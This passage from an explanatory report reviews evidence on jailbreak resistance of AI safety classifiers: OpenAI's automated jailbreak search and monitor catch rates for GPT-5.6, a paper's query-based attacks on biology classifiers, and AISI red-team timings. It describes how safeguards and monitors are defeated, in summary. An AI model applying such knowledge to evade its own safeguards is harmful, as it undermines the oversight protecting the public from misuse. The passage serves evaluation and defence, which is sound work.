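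F1 also gives a missed weapon recipe and a missed insult the same weight. A more relevant test uses cases that specialists have checked and reports results for each subject separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Its monitoring system caught only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, against 94.8% in biology, a gap that a combined score would have hidden. The test cases were fixed in advance, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the system would catch an attacker who keeps changing the request.

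### What automated search adds

Human testers get tired and tend to try variations on attacks they already know. Automated red-teaming can keep going, using the result of each attack to improve the next. Before launching GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks using computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

OpenAI then tested the best attack from this search on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it. The attack therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike many of the disguises in earlier studies. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the attack at first, and none after further repairs.

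This test is demanding because the attack has to keep working through hundreds of steps. But the final zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had specifically worked to stop. The result suggests that automated search can find weaknesses worth repairing, but it concerns cybersecurity and doesn't measure how well the biology filter would resist a similar search.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports automated attacks on classifiers for biological information. The attacks succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, and each cost a few hundred dollars. They needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries, about as many as all the participants together sent to Anthropic's original pair of classifiers. That many queries give an operator a chance to notice the attack and suspend the accounts, even when the classifier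 eventually fails. Tests of the classifier alone don't measure this protection.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI systems, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

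AISI also found large improvements in some systems. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert beat the first in about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a newly developed attack to beat the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI gives a similar figure, about five hours, for one model on biological misuse.

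AISI's seven hours can't be compared directly with the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's participants spent without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI does not name the systems in its comparison, and it used specialists who do this work regularly. A bounty programme's total adds up the hours of many people, some of whom repeat each other's failed ideas. The footnote about outside experts also suggests that skill matters more than total hours.

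AISI found much less progress outside biology, and large differences between companies. Some recent systems still failed against simple, widely available attacks. Models' general ability was also only weakly related to their resistance. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

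AISI later tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI describes the results in its system card. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. The testers had information that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on each classifier's decision. OpenAI does not report a corresponding AISI result for biology.

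Repairs can be quick. Four private testing organisations began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch. The system card appeared on 9 July, so the repairs took about five weeks at most. OpenAI also worked to block the specific attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that at least some of the repairs blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

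Cunningham and colleagues thank the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, FAR.AI and AISI for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but do not report what these groups found.

### How much comes from the makers

Most of the detailed evidence about these filters comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic ran the first bounty test, the public demonstration and the comparison of four systems, and everyone who wrote the second classifier paper works there. OpenAI produced the detection rates for GPT-5.6 and ran the automated search. AISI also studied that model, but its findings became public through OpenAI's summary. The makers of HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral also tested their own products.

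A company can choose which tests to run, what counts as passing and which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in appearing safe. Still, these companies have published unfavourable results, including the successful attack in the public demonstration, the experts' jailbreaks and AISI's success against GPT-5.6. That makes it less likely that they simply hide failures, but outsiders cannot know what else they found.

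Peer review strengthens this evidence only a little. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, so outside reviewers have examined its reasoning, but they could not repeat the experiments because the questions, rubrics, training data and classifiers are private. Publishing them would make the filters easier to defeat.

Outsiders can still test a company's public service, as BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal did, but usually without knowing the threshold or the written policy. Developers can give that information in confidence to a body such as AISI. However, AISI's trends report doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell which company's filter lasted seven hours and which lasted ten minutes.
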